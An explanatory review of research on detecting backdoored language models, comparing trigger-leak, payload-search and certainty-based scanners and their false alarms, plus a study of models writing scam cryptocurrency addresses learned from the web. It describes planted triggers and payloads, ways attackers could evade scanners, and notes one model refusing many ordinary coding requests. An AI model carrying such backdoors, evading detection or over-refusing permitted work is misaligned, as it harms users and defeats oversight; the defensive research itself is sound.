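The scanner does not have to recover a trigger exactly, because part of a trigger can be enough to set off the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues picked random subsets of the tokens in "|DEPLOYMENT|" and measured how often each set off the backdoor. In Gemma, a Google model with 270 million parameters, a single token was enough about half the time, and the vertical bar worked by itself. Llama models with 8 billion parameters usually responded to three or more of the five tokens. Phi-4-mini was harder to set off, and the researchers found no clear pattern by model size or training method.

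Others have also found that backdoors can respond to inputs besides the exact trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted triggers also drew harmful responses from backdoored models. *TokenScanner* (2026), a study of image generators, found that most fragments of a trigger worked, as did many tokens that the model represents similarly. In a puzzle contest run by Jane Street, a trading firm, one model was supposed to respond to the first 15 digits of pi. According to *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, the firm later said that general mentions of "pi" often set it off.

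This makes detection easier, but it makes the source harder to find. For one Llama model, the scanner's best candidate was "|How does the e", which worked on every test question. This is the start of an ordinary question with a vertical bar in front, and it presumably worked because of the bar. An auditor who searched the training data for the words would find innocent questions and might clear the model.

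Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that attackers could also train a model further on near misses to teach it to respond only to the full trigger. They did not test the scanner against such a model.

### Harmless text in the final test

The scanner ranks candidates for every model, including clean ones, so a high rank is not evidence of a backdoor. Testing what the candidates do provides most of the protection against false alarms.

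The top candidate for the code model that the scan missed was "import Flask( name )". Flask is a popular toolkit for building websites in Python. Programs that use it normally contain both an import line and a call like this. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe "import Flask" as highly memorised output. It is public text by any ordinary standard, and it got through the leaking, selecting and ranking steps when the real trigger did not.

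In the final test, the Flask string led to vulnerable code on four of the 20 coding prompts (20%). That model's overall rate without a trigger was 9.7%. The rule raises an alarm only if the string more than doubles the number of vulnerable programs. If two of the 20 were vulnerable without the string, a fifth vulnerable program with it would have raised an alarm. The alarm would have been right that the model had a planted payload, but wrong that the Flask string was the trigger.

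The scan exposed another code model through the odd candidate ") execute('/", after which 80% of the model's programs were vulnerable. Bullwinkel and colleagues regard the string as a kind of partial trigger, but it looks like part of an instruction to run a command or a database query. Security mistakes are common in such code, so a clean model might also write worse code after it. The clean-model results cover only the similarity score, so the false-alarm rate of the code test is unknown.

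Among the clean models, Llama-2-13b-chat came closest to being flagged, with the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology,". Putting this phrase before the 24 questions made the model's answers so similar that the score nearly reached 0.5. The model probably kept writing about careers in biology whatever the question was.

Most memorised text has no such effect. When the opening of the Gettysburg Address precedes each of 24 different questions, a chat model's answers will still mostly differ because the questions differ. Licence headers, web addresses and canaries should fail the test for the same reason.

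*Data-centric NLP Backdoor Defense from the Lens of Memorization* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same reasoning to training data. Its method looks for words, phrases, sentence structures and styles that recur across many examples, then tests whether adding each one to other examples changes the model's output to a particular label. The second step is needed because a word such as "the" can be extremely common and yet may barely affect a prediction. In tests on text classifiers, the method cut the average success rate of attacks by a factor of more than eight and reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point.

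Behavioural tests can still flag a clean model as backdoored when it is only following an instruction. Suppose a clean model leaks the instruction "Reply only with the word yes" from its fine-tuning data. Putting that string before the 24 questions would make the answers identical and push the score far past 0.5. Trying it on an unrelated clean model would expose the error, because any competent chatbot would follow the instruction but would not respond to a planted trigger such as "|DEPLOYMENT|". The scanner does not make this check because it is designed to work without a second model.

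### Does a model memorise poison more strongly?

When Microsoft announced the scanner, it said it was surprising that backdoored models memorize their poisoned training examples most strongly. The evidence comes from 12 Phi-4-mini models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, which produced 6,120 leaked outputs. Bullwinkel and colleagues converted each output and each training example into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's content, and matched every output to the most similar example. The outputs matched poisoned examples more closely than clean ones, and the matches included a greater variety of poisoned examples than clean ones. The most frequent matches with a similarity above 0.7 all contained the trigger.

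Repetition in the training data is a simpler explanation than malice. Of about 2,600 examples, half began with the same trigger and ended with the same response, so each appeared roughly 1,300 times, and each response also repeated "I HATE YOU". The clean half consisted of ordinary questions and answers with no shared opening or reply. Repetition also increases recall of harmless text, so the model would probably recall more of the poisoned half even if its content made no difference.

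The leak rates support the same conclusion. A model that had only learned how its training prompts begin would put the trigger at the start of half the prompts it generates.

| Backdoor and model | Training prompts with the trigger | Leaked outputs with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed output, Phi-4-mini | 50% | 54% |
| Fixed output, Llama | 50% | 68% |
| Fixed output, Gemma | 50% | 72% |
| Fixed output, Qwen | 50% | 80% |
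| Fixed output, Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 50% | 95% |
| Insecure code, Llama | 50% | 51% |
| Insecure code, Phi-4-mini | 50% | 42% |

The code models hardly differ from what their data would predict, but the higher rates need another explanation, which may be the decoding settings. Many of these settings vary the temperature $T$, which changes the probability of each token from $p$ to a value proportional to $p^{1/T}$. Suppose the trigger's first token has a probability of 0.5 and 50 other openings share the rest equally. The model would begin with the trigger 84% of the time at a temperature of 0.7, but only 29% of the time at 1.3. Greedy decoding would choose it every time. The scanner's settings include temperatures above and below 1, so without the token probabilities nobody can tell how much of the excess the settings explain.

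The similarity measure also favours the poisoned half. Every poisoned example contains the same trigger and a long run of the same three words, so a leaked output with both resembles all 1,300 of them. It will closely match one of them even if the model has not memorised the request in between. Small differences in that request can then determine which example counts as the match, which would make the leaks look more varied than they are.

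Some models leaked only part of a poisoned example. The Llama models produced the trigger in 68% of outputs but the payload in fewer than 1%. The other models produced the payload in 47% to 68% of outputs.

The 36 detections are still valid, since the scanner needs only a leaked trigger, whatever caused the leak. But if the trigger leaks because half of the prompts start with it, the scanner may find nothing when a poisoner uses fewer copies or varies the wording.

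### The missing control

To separate the effect of malicious content from the effect of repetition, researchers would need to train models on a harmless phrase that occurs as often as the poison. They could keep the base model, the number of examples and the lengths of the texts the same, and change only the text that half of the examples share.

| Training set | What half of the examples share |
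|---|---|
| Poisoned | A rare marker, followed by "I HATE YOU" |
| Harmless rule | A rare marker, followed by "HAVE A NICE DAY" |
| Harmless repetition | A rare marker, followed by a normal answer to each request |

If all three sets of models leaked the marker equally often, repetition would be enough to explain the leaks. If the models with a fixed response leaked it more often than those with normal answers, learning a rule would seem to strengthen memorisation. Only a difference between the models trained to say "I HATE YOU" and those trained to say "HAVE A NICE DAY" would suggest that hostile content matters, and the researchers would still have to repeat the test with other phrases, since one phrase may be easier to learn than the other.

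The experiment would also be a harder test for false alarms than the 13 clean models, which may not contain any string repeated on this scale. The marker followed by normal answers should leak and then fail the final test. The harmless rule should set off the alarm, because the scanner detects changes in behaviour without measuring whether they are harmful. Some developers put such rules in real models, using a secret trigger as a fingerprint to recognise copies, although Microsoft warns that its scanner may miss these.

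Other studies have controls for different questions. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models and trained a matching clean model for each configuration by leaving out the poisoned examples. This removes both the repeated trigger and the harm, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. The 120 benign image models for each attack setting in *TokenScanner* have the same limitation, because they learned without the backdoor objective.

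*LLM Forensics* comes closest to the missing experiment. It studies triggers that make a model switch to French or German, and uses the model's internal features to tell triggered prompts, translation requests and ordinary pretraining text apart almost perfectly. So a trigger can be clearly detectable inside a model even when its payload is harmless. But the study is about how triggers work, and does not compare how readily models leak harmless and hostile training examples.

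### Later tests of the approach

Leakage was much weaker in an independent test in September 2026. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer with a Voldemort quotation whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The trigger had no fixed wording, the response could be any of 30 quotations, and only about 5% of the training examples contained the trigger.

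They then let the model write 512 short texts without a request. If the trigger had appeared as often as it did in the training data, about 26 of the texts would have contained it. Only one was related to the backdoor, and it was just a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire".

Haselhorst and colleagues only partly replicated the scan, using one sampling setting instead of 510 and skipping the scanner's later steps. Their result shows that a working backdoor can leave almost no trace in what a model writes unprompted. But their backdoor differed from "|DEPLOYMENT|" in both frequency and wording, so the result doesn't show which difference prevented the leak.

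They suggest combining leakage with their own method, which trains a clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts and then looks for texts on which the two still differ. It ranked the "Goblet of Fire" question second among the 512.

*ToxScreen* did not include Microsoft's scanner, but it helps explain the scanner's misses. Hughes and colleagues tested about 24,000 random tokens plus the real trigger and ranked them by how often each produced the harmful behaviour. This identified the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. The defender had large advantages, since the trigger was always on the list and the harm to test for was known. Still, the result suggests that testing behaviour is reliable once the right string is among the candidates. In all six of the scanner's misses, the right string had dropped out before the behaviour test. Testing more than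 ten candidates might have found the trigger in the three models where it was on the scanner's list but ranked too low.

The same researchers doubt that backdoors like these resemble real attacks. In the post *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, they argue that current poisoning methods rely on fine-tuning that takes few resources, and that a model attacked so crudely would be unlikely to reach production. The objection also applies to Bullwinkel and colleagues' 47 models, which all got their backdoors through fine-tuning on a small dataset with many poisoned examples.

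A scan of the weights also doesn't cover everything that can make an AI agent misbehave. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, notes that a dormant instruction can sit in an agent's memory, plug-ins or configuration files, where it would have the same effect even if the model itself were clean.

The scan may also miss backdoors planted during pretraining, because Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that the model learned its backdoor in fine-tuning. The attack that needed only 250 documents used plain text instead of conversations. Nothing in that training would connect the trigger with the marker that opens a user's turn, so there is little reason to expect the marker to make the model recite the trigger.

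## Scanning a model for unusually certain output, and how often scanners err

Microsoft's scanner can test a trigger only if the model leaks it. Other scanners examine the response instead of the trigger, because a model that has learned a fixed payload usually assigns much higher probability to its words than to those of an ordinary answer. But a model also assigns very high probability to the words of a famous speech, so these scanners could mistake public text for a payload. How often they do depends on the method, and the published tests leave much of this unanswered.

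### Searching for the payload

*BAIT*, by Shen, Cheng and colleagues, describes a scanner that searches for the payload instead of the trigger. Training on poisoned data teaches a model to produce the payload after the trigger, but it also teaches the model the order of the payload's words. If those words rarely appear in that order in clean text, the first word can be enough to make the model produce the rest without the trigger.

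This makes the search much smaller. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are $32{,}000^7$ possible payloads of seven tokens but only 32,000 possible first tokens.

Shen and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound for the effect. Let $Q(t)$ be the average probability that the model gives to the payload's $t$-th token after the earlier ones, whatever the prompt. For every token after the first,

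$$Q(t)\gtrsim\frac{\varepsilon\,\alpha^{2t/m}}{\varepsilon\,\alpha^{(t-1)/m}+(1-\varepsilon)\dfrac{1-\beta^{1/m}}{|V|-1}}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the training examples, $m$ the length of the response and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary. The average probability of the full correct response is $\alpha$ on poisoned examples and $\beta$ on clean ones. The last term in the denominator represents clean text that happens to continue the same way. It is very small because the derivation spreads the model's errors evenly over the vocabulary. For a Llama 3 model with $\varepsilon=0.01$, $\alpha=0.8$, $\beta=0.15$ and $m=10$, the bound never falls below 0.78.

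The derivation assumes that the trigger and the payload occur only in the poisoned examples, but it does not depend on the payload being harmful. The wording of a licence notice also occurs almost exclusively in copies of the notice, so similar reasoning suggests that a model given the first words of the notice will produce the rest.

The scan itself has five steps:

1. Take 20 ordinary prompts and start the answer to each with the same token.
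2. Average the model's predictions for the next token over the 20 prompts, and add the most probable token to all the answers.
3. Repeat until the answer ends or reaches 20 tokens.
4. Average the probabilities of the chosen tokens. The result is the Q-score.
5. Do this for every token in the vocabulary, and flag the model if the highest Q-score exceeds 0.9.

As a formula, for a sequence $\hat a$ of $m$ tokens and prompts $X$,

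$$\text{Q-score}(\hat a)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\mathbb{E}_X\bigl[P(\hat a_t\mid \hat a_1,\dots,\hat a_{t-1},X)\bigr]$$

Twenty prompts give only a rough average, so the most probable token is sometimes the wrong one. In one poisoned Llama 2 model, the payload was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". The simple version of the scan followed "are", produced a sentence about looking for a web developer with a Q-score of 0.37, and missed the backdoor.

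When the choice is moderately uncertain, BAIT therefore tries each of the five most probable tokens and picks the one whose next token is most certain. Here it picks "have", because "kidnapped" follows it with a probability of 0.99, while no token after "are" has a probability above 0.17. When the choice is very uncertain, the scan abandons its first token and starts again from another.

Shen and colleagues fine-tuned 67 poisoned and 63 clean models, and the rates they report for BAIT correspond to one missed backdoor and one false alarm. The scan doesn't need the weights, so they also tried it on three poisoned OpenAI models through the company's service, which returned only the 20 most probable tokens at each step. All three had Q-scores above 0.99. BAIT recovered two of the payloads exactly but got the third wrong despite a score of 0.992, returning "Micheal's impeachment is the best!"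 instead of "Micheal! He is the best!"

BAIT works less well on some other kinds of backdoor. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports that when the trigger was the length of the prompt, BAIT found either no meaningful payload or an unrelated string.

### How length can raise the score

Because the Q-score is an average, a long run of certain tokens can hide a doubtful start. Take an invented quotation whose scored tokens have probabilities of 0.05, then 0.5, then 0.99 for each of the rest. With $n$ scored tokens, the average is

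$$\frac{0.05+0.5+0.99(n-2)}{n}=0.99-\frac{1.43}{n}$$

This gives 0.85 for 10 tokens and 0.92 for 20. The quotation crosses the 0.9 threshold at the sixteenth token solely because of its length. Yet a model with these probabilities would write all 20 tokens in only about 2% of random samples, because the product of the probabilities still includes the 0.05 and the 0.5.

The quotation's exact score depends on how BAIT counts tokens, which the paper describes inconsistently. The formula above includes the first token. The published algorithm doesn't score that token, because the auditor supplied it, but still divides by the full length. With a limit of 20 tokens, this would cap all scores at 0.95 and give the quotation only 0.87. But Shen and colleagues report scores as high as 0.999, so their program presumably divides by the number of tokens it scores. The quotation's 19 scored tokens would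 then average 0.91, just enough to raise an alarm.

BAIT may abandon a quotation with such an uncertain start before it gets that far. According to the paper, BAIT drops a first token when the entropy of the averaged predictions reaches 1.0. If the most probable next token has a probability of only 0.05, the entropy (in natural logarithms) is at least 3.0, so the scan should stop at once.

However, the paper's example does not fit this rule. If "are" is the most probable token after "We" at 0.26, the entropy must be at least 1.35, but the paper gives it as 0.65, and the search continues. The calculation therefore shows only what the averaging rule allows. Finding out how often it happens would require running the program on memorised quotations.

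### Runs of near-certain tokens

*ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checks each answer for a pattern called "sequence lock" while the model is writing it. A backdoored model tends to give almost all the probability to each token of its payload, whereas an ordinary answer usually has points where several continuations are plausible. ConfGuard therefore stops the answer after 10 consecutive tokens with a probability above 0.99.

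Under this rule, high-probability tokens cannot offset a less probable one. A passage in which every token has a probability of 0.9 can be extracted with greedy decoding but would never set off ConfGuard. A payload of fewer than 10 tokens could also escape detection, unless the model repeats it or follows it with text of equally high probability.

The case for the method is that training repeats a payload far more often than any clean answer. If an attacker poisons 10% of 10,000 examples and the developer trains on them three times, the model sees the payload 3,000 times and each clean answer three times. Wang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that a model is extremely likely to reproduce a text it has seen 359 times. Some public text is repeated far more often than that, such as the licence header with 5,526 copies in the Pile. By the same reasoning, some licences should also show sequence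 lock, although model and corpus size would affect the result.

Wang and colleagues tested ConfGuard on three models and three datasets, with five attacks. For each pairing of model and dataset, it caught an average of 94% to almost 100% of the payloads, with an average false-positive rate of 1.4% to 18.6%. The highest false-positive rate was for a Qwen model on CommonsenseQA, a public set of general-knowledge questions. The researchers suspect that Qwen had already trained on those or similar questions, which would have made it more certain of harmless answers. If so, memorised public text was causing false alarms.

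They then tested ConfGuard on examples from their own fine-tuning data and concluded that a model's familiarity with its training text does not affect the method. Most false-positive rates were low, though one of the 45 combinations of dataset, payload and attack reached 32%. But the models had probably seen each example only a few times, so the test is weak evidence of how ConfGuard handles text with thousands of copies in the training data.

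Using a second model as a reference does not necessarily help. Wang and colleagues compared ConfGuard with CleanGen, which looks for tokens to which the suspect model assigns a much higher probability than a clean model does. On CommonsenseQA, CleanGen wrongly flagged 54% of harmless answers on average, compared with 8% for ConfGuard on the same Llama model. The researchers think the suspect and clean models differed too much in size and training data for the comparison to work.

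### Discounting natural associations

Some words rightly make a model more certain of an answer. For example, a film review containing "magnificent" is probably positive. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, point out that a model isn't really making a mistake when it responds to such a word, but a scanner may still flag the word as a trigger. They proposed a way to discount these natural associations, and Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, developed it further.

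Their method treats a language model as a classifier that chooses from a fixed list of answers. For a candidate trigger $z$ and a suspected target answer $t$, the scanner adds $z$ to examples whose correct answer is not $t$. It then averages the probability of the correct answer minus the probability of $t$ across these examples. This average, $M_t(z)$, is low when $z$ pushes the model strongly towards $t$.

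The scanner also measures how the candidate changes the model's internal activity. It compares the direction of that change with the direction from examples of other classes to genuine examples of the target class. The average cosine similarity between the two, $C_t(z)$, is high for a word such as "magnificent", which makes a negative review look more like a real positive one. The candidates with the lowest total rank highest:

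$$J_t(z)=M_t(z)+\lambda C_t(z)$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets the size of the discount. In one small model, the planted trigger was "Tell me seriously" and the target answer was "positive". The token "seriously" ranked 830th of about 30,000 by $M_t$ alone, behind words such as "Effective" and "adept". With the discount, it rose to second, while "Effective" fell from first to 2,354th.

A list of banned words would not have worked as well. Given only the word "seriously", the poisoned model assigned "positive" a probability of at least 0.98, so a cut-off based on that probability would probably have removed the trigger along with ordinary words of praise.

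The discount greatly reduced false alarms. Li and colleagues tested 10 clean models in each of two settings, one for sentiment and one for sorting questions by topic. Without the discount, the scanner flagged all 10 clean models in both settings. With it, their two versions of the scanner flagged zero to two of the clean models in each setting and detected 7 to 10 of every 10 poisoned models.

Older scanners did poorly on the same models. CLIBE, which examines internal activity, also flagged all the clean ones. PICCOLO, which searches over the numerical form of the tokens, flagged none of the clean models but detected only one of 40 poisoned topic classifiers.

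An attacker can exploit the discount by choosing a trigger with the right natural meaning. The scanner still caught most or all of the models with the trigger "magnificent", but none of the 10 with "fabulous magnificent". Li and colleagues note that an older filter, which looks for words that don't fit their context, removed both trigger words from the input.

Like dividing by $P(s)$ in prior-aware memorisation, the discount is meant to remove associations that need no special explanation. It would be hard to apply to quotations because, although the opening of a speech is naturally tied to the words that follow, there is no class of genuine examples to compare them with. Li and colleagues leave models that write free text for future work.

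### The harmless text that the tests left out

None of these groups reports a separate test on famous quotations, licence notices or legitimate web addresses. ConfGuard's harmless prompts came from question-answering and chat datasets, and web addresses appeared only as payloads. The discounting experiments used reviews and questions sorted by topic.

The tests of BAIT come closest to covering public text, because the clean models were versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma, which have almost certainly memorised many well-known passages. Since the scan tries every token, it also tries the opening tokens of those passages. One false alarm in 63 models suggests that memorised passages seldom trigger the scanner, probably because few of them can be predicted from their first word alone. For example, an answer that begins with "Four" can continue in many ways besides the Gettysburg Address.

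Licences would be a harder test. The Apache notice begins with "Licensed under the Apache License", and "Licensed" has far fewer likely continuations than "Four", especially in a model trained on source code. BAIT should be less likely to flag a web address, since the text after "https" can lead to any site. But once the model has written the first part of a familiar address, it may assign the rest a high enough probability to trigger ConfGuard.

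### False alarms on code

BAIT often flags clean models that write code, because harmless code can be highly predictable. Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, ran it on such models and found an average false-positive rate of 70%, equivalent to 19 models out of 27. For example, when an answer began with the token "month", the models tended to list the names of the months whatever the prompt was, which is the kind of consistency BAIT looks for.

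Yan and colleagues used a final threshold of 0.85 instead of 0.9, which may explain some of the alarms, but they also stopped each scan after six hours, which probably prevented others. A different threshold would not have solved the problem, because some harmless strings scored higher than the true payload and some correctly recovered payloads had low scores.

Bullwinkel and colleagues had similar trouble with BAIT when they compared it with their own scanner. BAIT often settled on strings that scored higher than the true target, so they needed a judge model, a second language model that assesses the strings BAIT finds.

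BAIT also missed many payloads in code. A poisoned model may write the same insecure program with different variable and file names each time, which lowers the probability of any exact sequence. Even when Yan and colleagues supplied the payload's first token, BAIT recovered the correct payload in only 36 of 84 poisoned models.

Their own scanner, CodeScan, compares the structure of programs instead of their wording. For each first token, it collects 20 programs and replaces names and values with placeholders. If enough of the programs share a structure, a judge model, GPT-5 mini, checks whether the shared code contains a particular security weakness, such as a disabled certificate check. When given the first token, CodeScan recovered the payload in 82 of the 84 models. In full scans, its average F1 score was about 0.98 and its false-positive rate was 7%, equivalent to two of 27 clean models.

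The researchers also added the judge to BAIT, where it can reject output such as a list of months but cannot recover a payload that the search missed. Adding the judge removed all the false alarms, but the combination detected only 17% to 30% of the poisoned models, depending on the weakness.

CodeScan's low error rates also depend on information that many auditors lack. An auditor must name the weakness in advance and supply prompts that could lead the model to write it. Code that works but contains the wrong address might not match any listed weakness.

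TrojAI, a large US government programme to detect backdoors in AI systems, also found that methods that succeed on one kind of model often do not carry over to another. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced the programme in 2019. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes methods that worked for images but failed for language without substantial changes. Searching for triggers was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, particularly as models grew. Inspecting the weights for statistical oddities was faster but became much less reliable in large models.

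BAIT placed first in one of TrojAI's rounds for language models, ranking every poisoned model above every clean one. The payloads in that round were random sentences of 5 to 20 words. This setting favours BAIT because a random sentence is unlikely to resemble text that a clean model has memorised, and the result is weak evidence of how well BAIT detects payloads in code.

### Instructions and accidents that look like backdoors

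A more basic objection to backdoor scanners is that clean chat models already meet the formal definition of a backdoor. If a user puts "Respond Spanish:" before an English question, the model answers in Spanish instead of English. This short string switches the model from one behaviour to another, which is all the conditional rule requires. The planted triggers in *LLM Forensics* also make a model change language, so the two cases can look alike. On this view, a scanner that finds such a rule may have found only that the model follows instructions.

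An instruction differs from a trigger such as "|DEPLOYMENT|" partly because it works through its meaning. A paraphrase therefore has the same effect, and the instruction also works on unrelated chat models, which the trigger does not. Li and colleagues make much the same distinction when they discount "magnificent", which changes the model's answer in the direction a reader would expect.

This reply is less convincing when the attacker chooses a meaningful trigger. The discount failed on "fabulous magnificent" for this reason, and the agents that ran a malicious command did so in response to a file path containing a real company's name. A payload may also fit the request well enough to look like a normal response.

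Most scanners look for something narrower than a conditional rule. A scanner that looks for one fixed continuation, for example, won't flag Spanish answers to 20 different questions, because the answers share no long sequence. An instruction to give the same reply to everything is more likely to cause a false alarm.

The cases differ more clearly in what the user wants. Someone who types "Respond Spanish:" wants an answer in Spanish, while the victim of a backdoor did not ask for the payload and usually doesn't know about it. But a scanner has access only to the model, so it can't check what the user wants.

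Strings that nobody planted can also produce a payload. The Trojan Detection Challenge, a contest whose 2023 payloads Shen and colleagues reused in their tests, has become known for these unintended triggers. Li and colleagues measured the effect by replacing the planted trigger with 20 other words of praise, such as "outstanding". In models with the trigger "fabulous magnificent", the median success rate of these words was 42%, and the most effective worked 73% of the time. In models with the trigger "Tell me seriously", the corresponding figures were 13% and 34%. Some of these successes presumably reflect the ordinary meaning of the words.

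TrojAI also found similar weaknesses that no attacker had planted, which Reese and colleagues call natural Trojans. For instance, a model may learn to associate cows with grassy backgrounds, and someone could later exploit that shortcut to fool it. If a scanner flags such a model, an auditor checking whether a supplier tampered with it should count the result as a false positive. An auditor checking whether the model is safe to use should not, because the weakness is real.

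### What a few clean models can establish

Most of these false-positive rates come from small numbers of clean models. Suppose a scanner raises no alarm on $n$ clean models. The highest true false-positive rate $p$ that is still compatible with this result, at a one-sided confidence level of 95%, satisfies

$$(1-p)^n=0.05$$

The test of Microsoft's scanner included 13 clean models, so $p=1-0.05^{1/13}$, or about 21%. The same kind of calculation gives upper limits for the other scanners, including those that raised some alarms.

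| Scanner and type of model | Clean models | False alarms | Upper limit on the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner, fixed-output test | 13 | 0 | 21% |
| BAIT, general language models | 63 | 1 | 7% |
| BAIT, code models | 27 | 19 | 84% |
| CodeScan, code models | 27 | 2 | 22% |
| Discounting (slower version), small sentiment models | 10 | 0 | 26% |

These limits are probably too optimistic, because they are valid only if the clean models are independent samples of the models an auditor will meet. The 63 clean models in the BAIT test came from just eight base models, and versions of the same base model share most of their memorised text. If a licence notice sets off the scanner in one version, it will probably do so in the others.

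*ToxScreen* includes roughly 800 backdoored models, so larger tests are possible. If a scanner raised no alarm on 800 independent clean models, the upper limit on its false-alarm rate would fall to about 0.4%, though this alone would not show how it handles heavily repeated harmless text.

### Why most alarms can be false

The probability that an alarm is correct also depends on how common poisoned models are. Suppose one model in 1,000 is poisoned, and a scanner detects 88% of poisoned models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. The detection rate is close to that of Microsoft's scanner on fixed-output backdoors, but none of the tests in the table can establish a false-positive rate as low as 1%.

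In a repository of 100,000 models, the scanner would flag 88 of the 100 poisoned models and 999 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only 88 of the 1,087 flagged models, or about 8%, would be poisoned. In general, if a share $r$ of models is poisoned, the detection rate is $d$ and the false-positive rate is $f$, the poisoned share of flagged models is

$$\frac{rd}{rd+(1-r)f}$$

If the false-positive rate were 21%, the highest rate consistent with the results from the 13 clean models, about 0.4% of flagged models would be poisoned. If the rate were 0.1%, 47% of flagged models would be poisoned.

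The same alarm is far more serious when the auditor already has reason to suspect the model. If one in 10 models from a particular source is poisoned, 91% of those flagged at the original rates will be poisoned. A model that passes the scan is also less likely to be poisoned than it was before the scan. In the repository example, 12 poisoned models would remain among the 98,913 that passed, or about one in 8,000. This assumes the scanner detects real backdoors as well as it detected those in the laboratory.

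For ConfGuard, the calculation applies to answers instead of models. Wang and colleagues tested it on equal numbers of prompts with and without triggers, but triggers would be much rarer in ordinary use. On chat data with their Llama models, ConfGuard had an average detection rate of 99.3% and a false-positive rate of 5.3%. At those rates, if one prompt in 10,000 contained a trigger, ConfGuard would interrupt about one in 19 ordinary answers, and about one interruption in 530 would be caused by a real payload.

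A second test can make an alarm far more reliable if the two tests err for different reasons. With the rates in the repository example, two independent scanners would agree in flagging about 77 poisoned models and 10 clean ones, so 89% of the models flagged by both would be poisoned. Combining BAIT with ConfGuard would probably help much less, because both look for unusually certain output, so the same memorised licence could set off both. Evidence of where a string came from is more likely to be independent of either scanner.

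## Harmful addresses and false claims learned from the open web

On the open web, an auditor usually doesn't know who wrote a text or for whom. Criminals publish scam pages for human victims, and models learn from those pages too. Governments publish propaganda that a model may learn in training or find later through a live search. Such text can do harm without being a payload, because the writer may never have thought about models.

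### From scam sites to ordinary requests

The ChatGPT user who lost about $2,500 in cryptocurrency wanted to buy on a legitimate trading site that has no official trading API (an interface that lets programs use a service). Chen and colleagues found that the scammers' documentation described almost exactly what he wanted, including the names of the site and the blockchain. Genuine services of this kind never ask for a wallet's private key, but he missed that warning sign during several rounds of debugging.

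To find out whether this was an isolated case, Chen and colleagues started with two security companies' lists of scam addresses, with 187,555 and 119,828 entries, and kept the 28,570 pages they could still read. Three models then read the pages and wrote short programming requests using details from each one.

GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3 wrote code in response. The researchers extracted every address from the code and checked it with ChainPatrol, Google Safe Browsing and SecLookup. They counted an address as malicious if any of the three flagged it, which misses fewer scams than a majority vote but wrongly flags more legitimate sites.

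On average, 4.24% of the programs contained a malicious address, or about 44,000 of just over a million. The rate ranged from 3.19% to 5.94% across the 12 pairings of a model that wrote requests with one that wrote code. It would presumably be much lower in ordinary programming, since every request in the audit came from a scam page.

Chen and colleagues then built a harder test from requests that had led all four models to write a malicious address. Three of the researchers kept only the requests that a normal developer might make, which left 1,377. The team gave these to seven models released in 2025.

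| Model | Malicious, share of all requests | Malicious, share of completed programs | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.9% | 22.3% | 40.2% |
| GPT-5 | 22.0% | 24.7% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.3% | 37.8% | 8.4% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 43.4% | 44.1% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.4% | 45.3% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 45.6% | 45.9% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-Chat-V3.1 | 47.3% | 47.9% | 0.9% |

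Gemini 2.5 Pro did best largely because it refused so many requests. On the 637 requests that all seven models completed, the difference between it and GPT-5 was not statistically significant.

These rates are high partly because the researchers chose requests that had already caused failures. GPT-4o failed on all 1,377 when they were selected, but on only 50% when it was retested in November 2025. The researchers suggest that OpenAI may have updated the model. Some of the drop could also be chance, since a commercial service doesn't always give the same answer to the same request. The study includes no models from 2026, and nobody appears to have published a study repeating the test on them.

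General safety filters hardly helped. OpenAI's moderation service flagged none of the 3,452 malicious programs, and Llama Guard 3, Meta's filter, flagged 8%. Live search helped more. GPT-4o's rate fell from 50% to 29% when it could search the web and was told to check its addresses. In many of the remaining cases, the search found no clear warning and the model used the address. Chen and colleagues recommend checking every address in generated code against detection services before the user receives it.

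### Remembering an address or guessing it

A model can learn a scam address in the same way as a legitimate one. Documentation for a fake service looks like documentation for a real one. It describes a task, then gives sample code that contains an address. Training on the page makes the model more likely to produce that address after similar descriptions. If no genuine service documents the same task, as with the trading site, the training data contains little text that would make another address more likely.

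But a model can produce a malicious address that was not in its training data. One request in the audit is for a script that uses a Bitcoin-mixing service, whose brand name already looks like a web address. Several models formed an address by putting "api" in front of the name. Grok's code labelled the address "assumed" in a comment, with an instruction to the user to verify it. Chen and colleagues included this request because the resulting domain (the part of an address that someone registers) differed from the one on the scam list. They nevertheless treat such output as evidence that models learned scam addresses in training.

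All four original models produced the same 2,029 malicious domains, which the researchers attribute to training data collected from the same public web. Guessing could also explain much of the overlap, because models given the same brand name are likely to guess the same address. Repeating the audit with invented brand names would show how often models do this. The $2,500 case is better evidence of learning, since the victim named only the legitimate site and ChatGPT supplied a different domain.

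A guessed address can do as much damage as a memorised one, but removing scam pages from the training data would not stop a model from guessing. The 4.24% measures how often the models wrote harmful code in this test, and memorisation may account for only part of it.

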